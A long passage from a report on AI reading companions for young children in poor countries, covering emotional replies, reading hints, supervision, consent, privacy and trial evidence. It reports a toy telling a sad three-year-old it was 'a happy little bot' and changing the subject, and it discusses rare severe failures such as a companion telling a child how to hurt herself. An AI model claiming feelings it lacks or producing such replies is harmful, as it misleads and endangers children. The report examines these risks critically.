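The toy handled feelings badly in two opposite ways. It gave a five-year-old a reminder about guidelines. In doing so it claimed no feelings and encouraged no relationship, which satisfies much of the English standards, but the reminder was still a dreadful thing to say to a small child. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard him, told him it was "a happy little bot", and changed the subject. It claimed a feeling, which the English standards forbid, and left the boy without comfort.

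Jenny Gibson, who co-wrote the study, calls the first reply overcompensation. In Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), she suggests that the toy could call the remark sweet and explain, "I don't have feelings like you do", but should not affirm love. She adds that designers would have to test such a reply with families.

The toy was also poor at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it could not open the present and moved on. A companion can play along without breaking a rule against claiming to be a person. Replying "Thank you! Let's pretend I'm opening it" deceives nobody, because the child started the game and knows it is pretend.

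The study is limited evidence about reading companions because it filmed 14 children with one toy in one city and did not follow them over time. It cannot show whether any child became dependent or how common bad replies are, but it does show that bad replies happen. A fixed-text tool would have avoided both of these replies, though it would have responded to "I'm sad" by asking the child to read the line again. A conversational companion would probably mishear "I'm sad" more often than Gabbo did if it used a language that speech recognisers handle poorly. Finding out whether children in Kano or Patna would kiss the toy or ignore it would require a study there.

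### Four years with a reading robot

Longer studies are rare, but in *The robot that stayed*, Zhao and McEwen (2025) followed up after four years with Toronto-area families who had bought Luka, a tabletop robot that recognises picture books and reads them aloud. In 2021 the team had followed 20 families with a child aged three to six for about six months. In 2025 it interviewed 19 of them, when the children were aged seven to ten and had long outgrown Luka's lessons.

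Eighteen families still had the robot. Eight children described it as something like a friend or part of the family, and ten wondered aloud whether it had feelings or got lonely, usually with a laugh that suggested they knew it didn't. Many families cared about the robot, although use had dropped sharply after the first year and stayed low.

Most of these children stayed fond of the robot after they stopped using it, and did not become dependent on it. Two cases are less clear. One boy was briefly distressed when the battery ran out, crying "He's dead! We killed him!", but calmed down when the robot restarted. An eight-year-old girl who was afraid of the dark took the robot to her room because it made her feel that someone was there. She was using it for comfort, as other children use a blanket, and this would count as dependence only if she had stopped going to her mother or could not manage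 without the robot.

The study relies on what families remembered, has no comparison group and did not measure the children's friendships. Luka reads books aloud, so the results provide little evidence about a companion that converses. Luka is also an object that a child can keep on a shelf, whereas the girl in Bamako would use her companion on a shared phone and would suddenly lose the character if her mother sold the phone.

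### A child stuck on one word

Over-reliance usually starts small. Suppose a five-year-old is reading "The goat is in the hut" and stops at "hut". If the app said the word at once, she would finish the page sooner. But if it always does so, she learns that she can stay silent and wait for the word.

A better sequence gives away a little at a time:

1. **Wait.** The app stays silent for about five seconds after her last sound. An earlier hint could interrupt a child who was about to succeed.
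2. **Give the first sound.** The app plays a recording of the sound "h", not the name of the letter, and waits again.
3. **Blend.** It plays the three sounds slowly and close together and asks her to join them up.
4. **Say the word.** If she is still stuck, it says "hut" and asks her to read the whole sentence again, so that she finishes by reading and not by listening. The word should come back a page or two later.

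The whole sequence takes about 20 seconds, so ten hard words use up more than three minutes of a 15-minute session. Reading teachers commonly treat a text as too difficult when a child misses more than about one word in ten. An app that often reaches the fourth step should offer an easier story instead of more hints.

The app should adapt the steps to the language and the word. Teachers of Kiswahili often work in syllables, so the hints for "mbuzi" (goat) would be "mbu", then "mbu-zi" said slowly, then the whole word. Hindi letters normally stand for a consonant plus a vowel, so splitting them into single sounds would confuse a beginner. Sounding out an irregular English word like "one" produces nonsense, so the app should say the whole word instead. It should also say the word early when a child is close to tears.

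If the companion literally followed the English rule that a full answer should come after a genuine attempt, a child who stayed silent would never be given the answer. Some five-year-olds are too shy to guess aloud, and sometimes the microphone misses a quiet try. The companion should therefore count silence after two hints as an attempt.

An be kalan reverses this order by letting a reader play a recording of each phrase before trying it. This helps a child who has never seen her language written down, and it prevents many failed attempts. But a five-year-old can repeat a short phrase from memory without looking at the letters. The app could offer the recording first for new stories, and only after the child's first try for stories she already knows.

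The clearest experiment comparing hints with answers involved much older pupils. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey, roughly 14 to 17 years old, as they practised mathematics. Some used a chatbot that gave answers on request, some used one instructed to offer hints that teachers had helped to design, and others had no chatbot. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the answer-giving chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without a chatbot. Pupils who had received hints scored about the same as those without a chatbot.

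Evidence from younger children is more mixed. In the early 2000s, Jack Mostow's team at Carnegie Mellon University had a reading tutor randomly choose how to help primary pupils, aged roughly six to ten, with difficult words. Saying the word seemed to help most when the child met it again the same day, while a rhyming hint seemed to help more on later days. The results of both studies lean towards hints for lasting learning, although only Mostow's study concerned reading words. Neither study included five-year-olds, and it is acceptable for the companion to say the word after a child that age has tried for a few seconds.

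### Closing a session and answering "Are you my friend?"

A session should end at a natural stopping place that the child can see coming. The companion can say "One more page, then we stop", finish the story, and say goodbye once. It should not say that it will miss her, stop on a cliffhanger, or threaten to take away a prize if she misses a day. If she leaves in the middle, it should keep her place and say nothing.

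Fifteen minutes is a sensible session length for a young child. American schools use Amira with children aged five and over, and a scientist at the company told Schwartz that even for them the benefit levels off at around 25 to 30 minutes a session. The next section covers who enforces a limit at home.

The end of a session is a good time for the companion to encourage the child to talk to a person. Asking "Can you tell someone at home what the goat did?" gets the child to practise the story again and lets a grandmother who cannot read take part in the lesson. The child can still do this in the morning if nobody is free sooner.

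Children also need a goodbye when a pilot ends. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) found that children often bonded with a robot after only one week at home, and recommends preparing families for its departure. A maker that plans to switch off a companion should tell parents weeks ahead, have the character announce its last story, and leave the family something to keep, such as a printed copy of the child's favourite story.

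When a child asks "Are you my friend?", answering yes would be untrue in the ways that matter to her, even though it would please her, because the app cannot play with her, notice that she is ill or stand up for her. But a flat no may feel like a rejection, so the companion could tell a five-year-old, "I'm a reading app, not a person. I can help you read stories. A friend can play with you too." A nine-year-old can understand a little more, so it could tell her, "I'm a computer program, so I can't be a friend the way a person can. I don't have feelings, but I can help you practise." If either child says "I love you", the companion can reply, "That's a kind thing to say. I'm only an app, so I don't have feelings like you do. Shall we read the next page?"

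A maker can keep the elephant and still give these answers. For example, the elephant could be a character in the stories, such as the goat's best friend, while a plain voice listens to the child read and corrects her. This is close to the clearly framed roleplay that the English standards allow. The child would still have a character to love, and the voice correcting her reading would not have to claim to love her.

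Some children will say they have no friends. The companion should not offer itself as a replacement or ask why. It can say, "That can feel lonely. Tell a grown-up you feel safe with, and maybe they can help you find someone to play with." Then it can offer the child a story that needs two readers.

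## Using a companion with no adult present

An adult who supervises a child with a reading app does six jobs. She chooses the app, consents to how it uses the child's voice, corrects the app's mistakes, comforts the child, ends the session, and notices when something is wrong. When she is out at work, a brother, a teacher or a timer can take over some of these jobs, but no one does the others.

Safety guidance for schools assumes that an adult is present to carry it out. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), a British guide for nurseries, schools and colleges, acknowledges that no filter is fully effective and also calls for effective supervision, which a six-year-old alone at home does not have.

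### Four degrees of supervision

An adult can sit beside the child, be in the same room doing something else, look at a record of the session later, or not be involved at all. Where the adult is during the session matters less for choosing the app and consenting, which happen beforehand, but it matters a great deal for the other four jobs.

| Job | Adult beside the child | Adult in the room | Later review | No adult |
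|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Can put a wrong word right at once | Can help if the child asks | Can find errors that keep coming back | The child believes the error or ignores it |
| Comforting | Can stop the story and hold her | Can come when she cries | Too late for that day | A sibling may do it |
| Ending the session | Can see that she is tired | Can call her away | Can shorten the next session | A timer, a flat battery or boredom |
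| Noticing trouble | Sees her face and hears her words | Sees some of it | Sees only what the phone stored | Nobody does it |

What the adult knows matters too. A grandmother who cannot read could sit beside the girl in Bamako and still miss the false correction over "tree", but she would notice at once if the phone said a word that isn't Bambara.

When children use a companion in a classroom, a teacher is usually nearby. The Christian Science Monitor's *How AI helps to bridge learning gaps in Indian schools* describes half a dozen pupils in Bengaluru repeating English sentences after an Amazon speaker, which their teacher uses to supplement lessons. Chetan, a 13-year-old in the class, liked talking to the speaker, called Tara, but said he wanted "my teacher and Tara".

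### How often children are alone with AI

LSE's *Children and young people across the world call for safer, fairer AI* (2025) reports on interviews about AI use with children in Brazil, India, Kenya and Thailand. Few of the children had guidance from adults, many did not understand how companies collected their data, and most used free versions of AI tools, which tend to have weaker safeguards. According to Media and Learning's *RIGHTS.AI research project*, the children were aged 13 to 17, and there were only 15 in each country. Sixty interviews can show that unsupervised use happens, but not how common it is, and they provide little evidence about six-year-olds.

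Larger surveys also leave out younger children. UNICEF Innocenti (2026) surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of ten countries. Nobody seems to have counted how often younger children use a reading app alone. A six-year-old is probably more likely than a teenager to have someone nearby, but that person may be a nine-year-old rather than an adult.

The evidence about parents of younger children is better. The non-profit Worldreader makes BookSmart, a library of digital books that families read on their own phones. EdTech Hub's *Unlocking Literacy* describes a two-year study of BookSmart with about 1,800 third-graders in 12 schools outside Nairobi. Parents at every school attended a half-day introduction to the app. Some schools then added 12 weeks of phone messages, parent training, shared reading sessions or teacher-assigned reading, while control schools added nothing.

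None of the extra support produced a statistically significant rise in parents' engagement, and far fewer parents took part in it than in the first half-day. Reading set by teachers looked the most promising. Children became nearly five times as likely to read voluntarily after the project began, but every school had the introduction, so there was no comparison group without it. The study suggests that a maker may get one good meeting with parents and should put everything essential into it.

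Four in five of the families lived on less than $150 a month, and many parents worked several jobs. About 35% of caregivers had no smartphone of their own and borrowed one from relatives or neighbours. If a companion relies on a parent sitting down with the child every evening, the parent would often be unavailable, and sometimes the phone would be too.

### Tablets in Tanzanian villages

The best-known test of children learning without teachers is the Global Learning XPRIZE, a $15 million competition for software that could teach basic reading, writing and arithmetic within 15 months. XPRIZE's *Global Learning* describes the task as teaching these skills "without schools or teachers". Carnegie Mellon University, which entered one of the five finalists, reports that children aged 7 to 10 in 170 Tanzanian villages took part from late 2017. Each finalist's Swahili app went to 28 villages, and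 30 more served as a comparison group.

Bardack (2023) reports a gain in the children's early literacy skills of 0.46 to 0.59 standard deviations, which would lift an average child above roughly 68% to 72% of the comparison group. But after 15 months, about 40% of the children still could not read a single word of a paragraph.

But they did not learn alone. Every village had a paid "Mama" or "Baba" who looked after the tablets and the solar charging station and had instructions not to help with the lessons. Huntington, Goulding and Pitchford (2023), in *Expert perspectives on how educational technology may support autonomous learning*, interviewed 14 people who had run, judged or competed in the contest. The interviewees said many Mamas had helped anyway, by encouraging the children, guiding them when they were stuck, and admiring their progress. One woman opened her shop, a table and a tent,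 so that children had somewhere to sit.

Most of the interviewees lived in the United States, though at least four had spent time in the villages, and none was a child or parent from there. The XPRIZE Foundation also helped pay for the research. However, people who had worked on the competition had good reason to credit the software, so their praise for the Mamas is more believable. It is impossible to say how much the Mamas contributed, because every village with tablets also had a Mama. The trial measured the combined effect of an app, a paid adult and a charging station, and Huntington and colleagues conclude that the technology alone seems insufficient.

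The interviews also describe problems that a developer in an office might not expect. Some children broke tablets open to find out where the voice came from. In one village, children were afraid to go to the charging station because they had to cross an area where elephants had killed people. One team made its tablets stop working after 10 p.m. because it expected families without electricity to use them as lamps and drain the battery.

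### Tablets in Malawian schools

Malawi's government is putting onecourse, the software of one of the two joint winners, into all 6,000-plus of its state primary schools. Children work through a structured course on tablets at school to supplement ordinary lessons. Pitchford and Levesque (2024), in *Generation and synthesis of evidence for the efficacy of onecourse technology*, count at least nine randomised trials of the software in several countries, all with gains in reading and arithmetic. Levesque's organisation helps run the Malawian programme.

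The longest of these trials lasted two years, with a long interruption for Covid, and took place in only two schools (Levesque, Bardack and colleagues, 2022). At the end, about 40% of the children who had used tablets were still non-readers, meaning they could not read a word of a paragraph, compared with about 60% of those who had only ordinary lessons. So about one in five of the children who used tablets seem to have learned to read because of them.

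A larger and more independent test is under way. The AEA RCT Registry's *Last Mile Education Technology* (2026) describes a trial led by researchers at the University of Chicago that began with 348 schools, 125 of which received the programme. Its first follow-up was due in June 2026, but there seem to be no published results yet.

Two smaller findings from Pitchford and Levesque bear on supervision. In Sierra Leone, schools tried four ways of using the tablets, and the children who shared a tablet in pairs learned the most. In Britain, a settled routine accounted for 41% of the variation in how much four- and five-year-olds gained. The routine included a fixed time, a fixed place and a member of staff responsible for the sessions. Neither study randomly assigned these arrangements, so better-run classrooms may explain part of the differences.

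All these tablets ran fixed exercises and stories that people had written in advance, and none generated its own replies. There was therefore little reason to check for frightening or false answers to a child's questions. The trials measured learning and, in Tanzania, confidence and self-esteem, which improved. They are fair evidence for leaving a child of seven or older with a fixed-text tool if there are helpful adults in the village, but very weak evidence for leaving a six-year-old with a companion that converses.

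The nearest test of a machine talking to children at home comes from Karnataka, in southern India, where teachers tutor pupils in grades 3 to 5 in arithmetic by phone. Youth Impact's *Presenting Our AI Work at the AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) describes automated calls to about 500 households to check what the children had learned. Most families answered, but fewer participated meaningfully. The software had trouble with younger voices, television noise and shared phones, and the team changed the calls so that parents could help children respond when needed. Although the calls were scripted and had one narrow purpose, some children still needed an adult beside them.

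### Who can take over each job

If a parent has no way to judge an app, a teacher or a ministry can choose one and load it onto the phone. This works until the supplier changes the app. An offline phone keeps the version that was approved, but it won't receive corrections either. On a phone with internet access, a child who gets bored with the app can also open a general chatbot instead.

Other children can correct some of the companion's errors. In Tanzania, Huntington's interviewees saw groups of eight- and nine-year-olds set up their own "tablet schools" under a tree and take turns. A ten-year-old brother who reads well can tell his sister that she did say "tree" and that the phone is wrong. He may also read every word for her, or laugh at her mistakes. If he has to listen every afternoon, he is doing a teacher's work unpaid, and his own homework may suffer. Makers should welcome help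 from other children but not depend on it, so the companion should avoid explicit corrections when nobody is there to dispute them.

A reading companion is poorly suited to comforting a child. It may not detect that she is crying, and it cannot pick her up. A sibling, grandmother or neighbour can comfort her if one of them is near enough to hear. The maker can reduce the need for comfort by keeping sad or frightening stories out of the set a child can open alone. A story in which a goat dies is still worth including, but the child should read it in the evening, when someone can talk about it with her.

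A timer can end the session, but it works less well on a shared phone. If the limit applies to the phone, three siblings have to share 15 minutes. If it applies to each child's profile, a girl can get more time by tapping her brother's picture. An old phone's clock may also go wrong when the battery runs out, so counting stories is a useful second limit. The timer closes only the companion, which does little good if the child then watches videos for two hours.

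When no adult is present to notice trouble, the companion's maker can offer only a record of the session, and that record may be wrong or reach the wrong person.

### A report that a parent can hear

The Department for Education calls for usage reports to teachers in its standards, and it also lists a spike in night-time use as a sign of distress. If a mother brings the household's only phone home after dark, her child can use the companion only at night, and a product that followed this rule literally could flag the child as distressed.

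For a parent who cannot read, the report should be a recording in the home language that plays when she taps a picture. Twenty seconds is enough: "Someone read the story about the goat today, for ten minutes. Ask her what the goat ate." The recording uses "someone" because the phone cannot reliably tell which child was reading. Software that recognised each child's voice would solve this, but it would have to store a voiceprint for every child in the house.

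The report should leave out marks. A score of eight words out of ten may reflect the recogniser's mistakes rather than the child's, and some parents would punish her for it. Time spent and stories finished are less informative, but the phone can record them correctly. The question about the goat is probably more useful than either figure, because it gets the mother talking to her daughter, and she may then notice if the girl is unhappy.

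Teachers can use more detail, such as words that many pupils find hard, but they have very little time. If 60 pupils each read for 15 minutes a day, they produce 15 hours of recordings daily. A teacher could instead hear each child read for one minute a week, which takes an hour. Teachers could also phone pupils. Youth Impact reports that more than 50,000 teachers in Karnataka tutored pupils by phone in a single school year. A call lets an adult hear how a child sounds, though the child may not speak freely if her family is listening.

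### Consent when the phone belongs to someone else

India's new rule on children's data shows how hard consent is to check. From 13 May 2027, a company must obtain a parent's verifiable consent before it processes a child's data, and must check that the person claiming to be the parent is an identifiable adult (DPDP Wiki's *Rule 10*, 2025, which reproduces the official text). This check should stop a ten-year-old from consenting for his sister, but an uncle or a neighbour who owns the phone could pass it. In the BookSmart study, about a third of caregivers depended on someone else's phone.

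Indian schools and childcare centres can use children's data for some purposes without parental consent (Nagar, 2025, *DPDP Rules carve out key exemptions for healthcare providers*). A girl may therefore need no parental consent to use a companion at a childcare centre, but need it to use the same app at home.

The *Guidance Note for Processing Children's Data* (2025) from Kenya's data regulator, the ODPC, deals more directly with who may consent. It has separate sections on verifying age and on verifying the authority of a parent or guardian. A grandmother who has no papers for the child she is raising may still find it difficult to prove that authority. A companion's maker would face the same problem in Nigeria and South Africa.

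A written notice is useless to a parent who cannot read, and few who can read would finish one. Somebody the family knows should explain the app aloud in the family's language, let the parent try it, then ask her to explain what the app does with her child's voice. If she can't, the explanation has failed and her consent means little. Villagers in the Tanzanian trial asked whether the tablets would listen to what happened in their houses. A reading companion does listen, so the explanation should cover when the microphone is on, how to turn it off, and where the sound goes.

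A parent may also agree to microphone use because the teacher who asks has power over her child's schooling. She needs to hear that refusing will not disadvantage her or her child, and this has to be true. If she refuses, her child should still be able to play the stories with the microphone off. The child should have the same choice every time she opens the app.

Amnesty International Kenya and 5Rights Foundation urged the Kenyan regulator in *Comments the Draft Guidance Note for Processing Children's Data* to emphasise companies' responsibility to protect children rather than rely on parents' consent. They have a good case, since a mother who sells vegetables 14 hours a day cannot check what a company does with her child's data. But dropping consent altogether would leave the company and the school to decide whether a child uses the app. Consent works best as a way for families to refuse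 the app, and should never permit its maker to do something with a child's voice that would otherwise be wrong.

### Where the recording goes

Processing speech on the phone is the best protection available because the company never receives a recording that it could leak, sell or hand over. The offline Bambara recogniser described earlier shows that this is practical. A lawyer in each country would need to determine whether speech recognition on the phone still counts as "processing" the child's data, but asking for consent anyway is the cautious course.

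On-device processing moves part of the risk into the home. If the app keeps a child's recordings so that she can replay them, a cousin who borrows the phone or someone who buys it second-hand can replay them too. The company also can't delete anything from a phone that never connects to the internet. The app should therefore erase each recording automatically when the child leaves the page.

Automatic deletion deprives developers of the recordings they most need, those of small children misreading words in noisy rooms, and this is a real loss in a language like Bambara. But children should not have to supply training data in return for practising at home. Developers can collect such recordings in separate sessions where they pay the families, explain the purpose, and have an adult present. The Department for Education expects companies not to train models on learners' personal data without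 a confirmed lawful basis.

The hardest conflict is between a child's privacy and an adult's ability to check the companion. If a girl uses her uncle's phone and it stores everything, he can listen to what she said about him, but if it stores nothing, nobody can find out that the companion frightened her.

When a companion generates its replies, storing only its side of the conversation doesn't keep the child's words private. Anyone who hears "I'm sorry your uncle scared you" knows what the child said. Even in a fixed-text tool, a log showing that the phone played "it isn't your fault" would reveal that the child had confided something, so the household's record should leave out all safety replies.

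An adult can check a fixed-text companion without monitoring what the child says, by listening beforehand to every story and reply the app can play. Generated replies can't be checked this way because they don't exist until the child speaks. The app can instead send protected logs to trained reviewers, who can also handle urgent alerts. An offline phone can't send logs or alerts, so companions should use fixed text on any phone that a child may use offline and alone.

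### The default, and an afternoon in Kwale

A maker might offer conversation only when an adult is present, but the app has no dependable way to confirm this. A child can tap "yes", learn a PIN by watching her mother type it, or ask her brother to speak in a deep voice. The companion should therefore behave at all times as if the child were alone:

- It opens on fixed text that local adults have checked, and turns the microphone on only while the child is reading.
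- It plays the correct word when in doubt, and does not tell the child that she was wrong.
- It stops listening to the child read after about 15 minutes or two stories a day, whichever comes first.
- It erases recordings page by page, and keeps only the time spent and the stories finished.
- It gives the family a short spoken report with no marks and none of the child's words.

The drawback is that children lose generated conversation at home, even when an adult would have been sitting beside them. The app can still ask questions, which were what helped children understand stories in the experiments by Xu's team. It can play a recorded question such as "What do you think the goat will do?", pause, and carry on with the story whatever the child answers. Bounded conversation can remain available at a school or learning camp, where a teacher starts the session on a device she controls and someone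 can receive alerts.

Suppose a six-year-old girl lives in a village in Kwale County. Her mother sells vegetables in town and gets home at half past seven, after dark. An old smartphone with no SIM card stays in the house. The girl has a ten-year-old brother, and an aunt lives next door. One Sunday, a mentor from the school spends an hour with the mother, who listens to the stories and the recorded replies and asks whether the phone can send her daughter's voice to anyone. The mentor shows her that it can't, and she agrees to let her daughter use the companion.

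On Monday at four, the girl sits on the step and opens a story in Kiswahili. She reads "mbuzi" correctly, but a motorcycle drowns out the end of the word. The app plays "mbuzi" and goes on to the next phrase. Her brother says she had it right the first time, and she believes him. After two stories, the app says goodbye and will not listen to her read again until the next day. She wants more, so her brother reads to her from a schoolbook for a few minutes, then leaves to play football.

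In the evening, the mother taps the picture and hears that someone read two stories that day. She asks what the goat ate, and her daughter gives a long answer. Then they listen to a third story together with the microphone off, which doesn't count toward the next day's reading time.

If something had frightened the girl at five o'clock, the phone would have no record of it, and her mother would find out only if the girl told her or seemed upset. The aunt is a better safeguard than anything on the phone, so the mentor should also ask on that Sunday whether the aunt can look in during the afternoon. On days when the aunt is away and the mother comes home too tired to talk, the girl still gets 15 minutes of reading practice, but nobody has supervised her.

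## Whether an imperfect companion is better than none

The girl in Kwale practises with an app that sometimes mishears her, and no adult is watching. On many afternoons her alternative is no reading practice at all. That fact is the basis of a strong argument for releasing companions early, before their makers have fixed every fault:

1. Many children will otherwise get no comparable help.
2. The companion improves their reading.
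3. Its expected harm is smaller than that gain.
4. No safer option gives most of the gain.

Makers should therefore release the companion. Anyone who accepts all four premises and still wants to wait has to explain why children should go without something that does them more good than harm. However, the premises may be true of an app that listens to children read fixed stories but not of one that chats about anything.

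### Supporters and opponents

Shantanu Sinha, a product director at Google, came close to making this argument in a foreword to Sattva's *Read Along Impact Assessment Study Report* (2020), a study Google supported. He cited a United Nations figure of 617 million children and adolescents without basic literacy, and wrote that an offline app on cheap phones reaches the "children who need it the most". According to Google's *Initial Pilot Findings* (2019), the company had put the app on its public store after a three-month pilot in one Indian district, while calling for more research. XPRIZE likewise presents its Tanzanian competition as showing that children can learn on their own. Google and XPRIZE were both promoting software with prewritten lessons or stories, so neither was defending open conversation with small children.

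On the other side, Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world* (January 2026) concludes that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently overshadow its benefits. Mishra (2026), a member of the report's task force, writes in *An AI Premortem* that the team consulted more than 500 students, teachers, parents and others across 50 countries and reviewed over 400 studies. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, objects that the report does not systematically weigh the evidence. That is a serious weakness in a claim that risks outweigh benefits. The conclusion is also about children's education in general, so it can't settle what is best for a child who has no teacher.

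### What children could get instead

Some children have almost no other help with learning to read. This was true of most children in the Tanzanian tablet trial. Before it began, 74% had never gone to school and 80% had never had reading lessons at home, according to EdSurge's *The 5-Year, $15 Million Global Learning XPRIZE Competition Is Over* (2019).

In many other places, children go without help because nobody has paid for it. In *How to Build a Reader*, Andersen, Graffy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 80 low-fee private schools in Ghana to either a control group or a programme that gave first-grade teachers training, partly scripted lesson plans, pupil workbooks and coaching. After nine months, pupils in the programme scored 0.504 standard deviations higher in reading than the control group, enough to lift an average child above about 69% of that group. The share who could not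 read any words in a passage fell by more than 40%. Gains in reading speed and comprehension were smaller and not statistically significant.

The programme costs $48 for each additional pupil. The non-profit that runs it expects to bring this down to $6 by 2029, but that is a forecast from its own budget.

Phone tutoring needs less equipment, because a tutor rings the family. Noam Angrist and colleagues ran randomised trials of it in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda while schools were closed during the pandemic. According to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, 48% of fourth-graders in Uganda who received the calls could do division at the end, compared with 10% of those who did not receive them. Across the trials, Angrist puts the average gain at 0.30 to 0.35 standard deviations.

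These gains were in arithmetic, and a tutor on the phone cannot see the page a child is reading. In *Live Tutoring Calls Did Not Improve Learning during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues (2023) found no effect of phone tutoring on mathematics or language scores in Sierra Leone, and suggest that limited take-up was part of the reason. Teacher coaching is therefore the better-supported alternative for reading.

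The first premise is false for a ministry that can afford $48 a pupil, but it may well be true for a mother who has a phone this evening and no say in the ministry's budget. The danger is that the ministry will adopt her reasoning, buy the app because it is cheaper, and stop looking for money to coach teachers.

### Whether reading apps teach reading

The best evidence on children using a reading app alone comes from Google's pilot of Read Along in 200 villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. Surveyors installed the app for 920 children in grades 1 to 5, showed each family how it worked, and then left them to use it on their own. Another 600 children did not get the app. Among children who were not already at the top reading level, 64% of those with the app had moved up at least one level after three months, compared with 40% of those without it.

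That is a large difference for a free app, but Google analysed the results itself and does not say that it assigned children at random. Every child had an Android phone at home and 68% went to private schools, so these were not the poorest children. The other group received no storybooks, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the app's corrections and how much from reading more.

The larger study by Sattva tested 6,094 children in six parts of India and retested 5,012 of them. It compared three ways of delivering the same app, again without random assignment. Children made significant gains in Hindi and Marathi when a facilitator set the app up with the family at home, and in English when facilitators ran sessions on a shared community tablet. There was no significant gain in any of the three languages when facilitators only told schools about the app and left families to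 download it. Releasing a companion in an app store and waiting for downloads closely resembles this third method.

An older study shows how quickly gains can fade. *Improving Child Literacy in Africa* (Mills-Tettey, Mostow and colleagues) describes a 2007 experiment in Accra, Ghana, with a computer tutor that listened to children read English stories. The 89 children came from three schools, and half used the tutor for nine weeks while the others waited. At a public school in a poor area, the first group gained 61 correct words a minute and the waiting group gained 23.

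The first group at that school started far ahead, at 66 words a minute compared with 26, although the team had assigned children at random. These children lost about 40 words a minute, two-thirds of their gain, during the following school holiday, when they no longer had the tutor. Children at a better-off private school made no measurable gains with the tutor. Staff were in the room throughout, so the study provides little evidence about children practising alone.

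An app also has to hold a child's interest. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials of an AI literacy tutor with American primary pupils. Among pupils whom schools expected to use it by themselves, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never opened it. Average use was two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, although the supplier recommends 30. Pupils who used it tended to be the stronger ones. Adding a person to encourage the children raised the number of stories they read by between 71% and 80%, but did not raise their reading scores. A maker should not assume that a girl in a village without electricity will keep using an app just because she has it, even though she has less to distract her than American pupils do.

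These studies and the tablet trials in Tanzania and Malawi together give moderate support to the second premise for fixed-text apps that children actually use. There seem to be no published learning trials of companions that converse with young children in poor countries. J-PAL's *Accelerating Foundational Literacy and Numeracy through Artificial Intelligence in Tanzania* describes a planned trial, in about 30 public schools, of an AI platform for the first three years of primary school. A World Bank trial of an AI reading tutor in Colombia is due to end in January 2027, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Can AI Tutors Teach Struggling Readers?* (2026), but its pupils are in secondary school.

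### The Sierra Leone trial

Supporters of generative AI in poor schools now have a good randomised trial to cite. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini model, in about half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. On tests written and scored by an outside company, pupils in the classrooms that used Guided Learning gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or almost twice the estimate.

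*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes this result as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. That sounds more impressive than it is, because pupils in poor countries typically gain so little in a year. The same result would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th, which is still worthwhile for 12 to 15 hours of lessons.

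The trial is weak evidence about a child reading alone, mainly because adults did so much. Teachers set each lesson's goal, wrote the opening prompts, walked round the room while pupils worked in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards. A field monitor at every school charged the devices and fixed faults. The LearnLM team says the teachers' contribution was just as essential as Gemini's.

The pupils were also 13 or older, because the team restricted Gemini to that age group and planned to move younger children to other classrooms. They typed their questions and read the replies, which a child learning to read cannot do. Even with teachers present, about 2,900 of the 113,344 messages were off topic, and a five-year-old alone at home would probably go off topic more often.

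The gains also went mostly to pupils who were already good at mathematics. The benefit rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation a pupil started above the average. At that rate, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. This result should worry supporters of early release, since their case rests on the children who are furthest behind.

### How much harm a clean record can hide

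The results of a learning trial already include the effects of a companion's small teaching errors. If false corrections discourage children, their reading scores will be lower. But a trial with a few hundred children can easily miss a rare, severe failure, such as telling a child how to hurt herself or sending her back to the person who beats her.

The 3/*n* limit that applied to benchmark prompts also applies to conversations, and it is easy to derive. Suppose the chance of a severe failure in any one conversation is *p*, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that *n* conversations all go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

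(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The deployment of Rori, the mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, included 8,755 conversations. Even if none had contained a severe failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 3/8,755, or about 1 in 2,900. At that rate, a million conversations a day would include about 340 severe failures.

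This is an illustration, not an estimate of how often Rori fails. It assumes that none of the 8,755 conversations contained a failure, but nobody read them all. The true failure rate could also be far below the upper bound. Even if Rori never failed with older pupils who type, that would be weak evidence about conversations with a five-year-old speaking Hausa.

| Conversations with no severe failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day at 1,000 conversations | Failures a day at 1 million |
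|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 15 | 15,000 |
| 8,755 | 1 in 2,900 | 0.3 | 340 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 |

The figures in the table depend on reviewers noticing every severe failure. If they notice only half, the highest plausible rate doubles, and there could be nearly 700 severe failures a day at the larger scale even if reviewers found none in 8,755 conversations.

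If a girl uses a companion 200 times a year and one use in 2,900 leads to a severe failure, about one child in 15 like her would meet such a failure within the year. Release would then do more good than harm only if one severe failure were less than about 15 times as bad as one child's yearly reading gain is good. Some bad replies would meet that condition, because a child may soon forget them. A reply that leads to another beating might not meet it under any plausible weighting of the harm against the reading gain.

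The third premise is therefore unproven for a companion that converses. A maker cannot prove it by pointing to a few thousand conversations without a scandal, or disprove it from the upper bound. Totals also hide who benefits and who is harmed, since many children would gain a little while the worst replies would probably go to children who were already in trouble.

### What conversation adds to fixed text

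If a fixed-text tool is available, a conversational companion should be compared with that tool rather than with nothing, which is the usual comparison in arguments for early release. The tool already lets the child read aloud and hear the correct words, so the companion's extra benefit is whatever the child learns from conversation. Its extra harms include any frightening, false or adult replies the model might generate.

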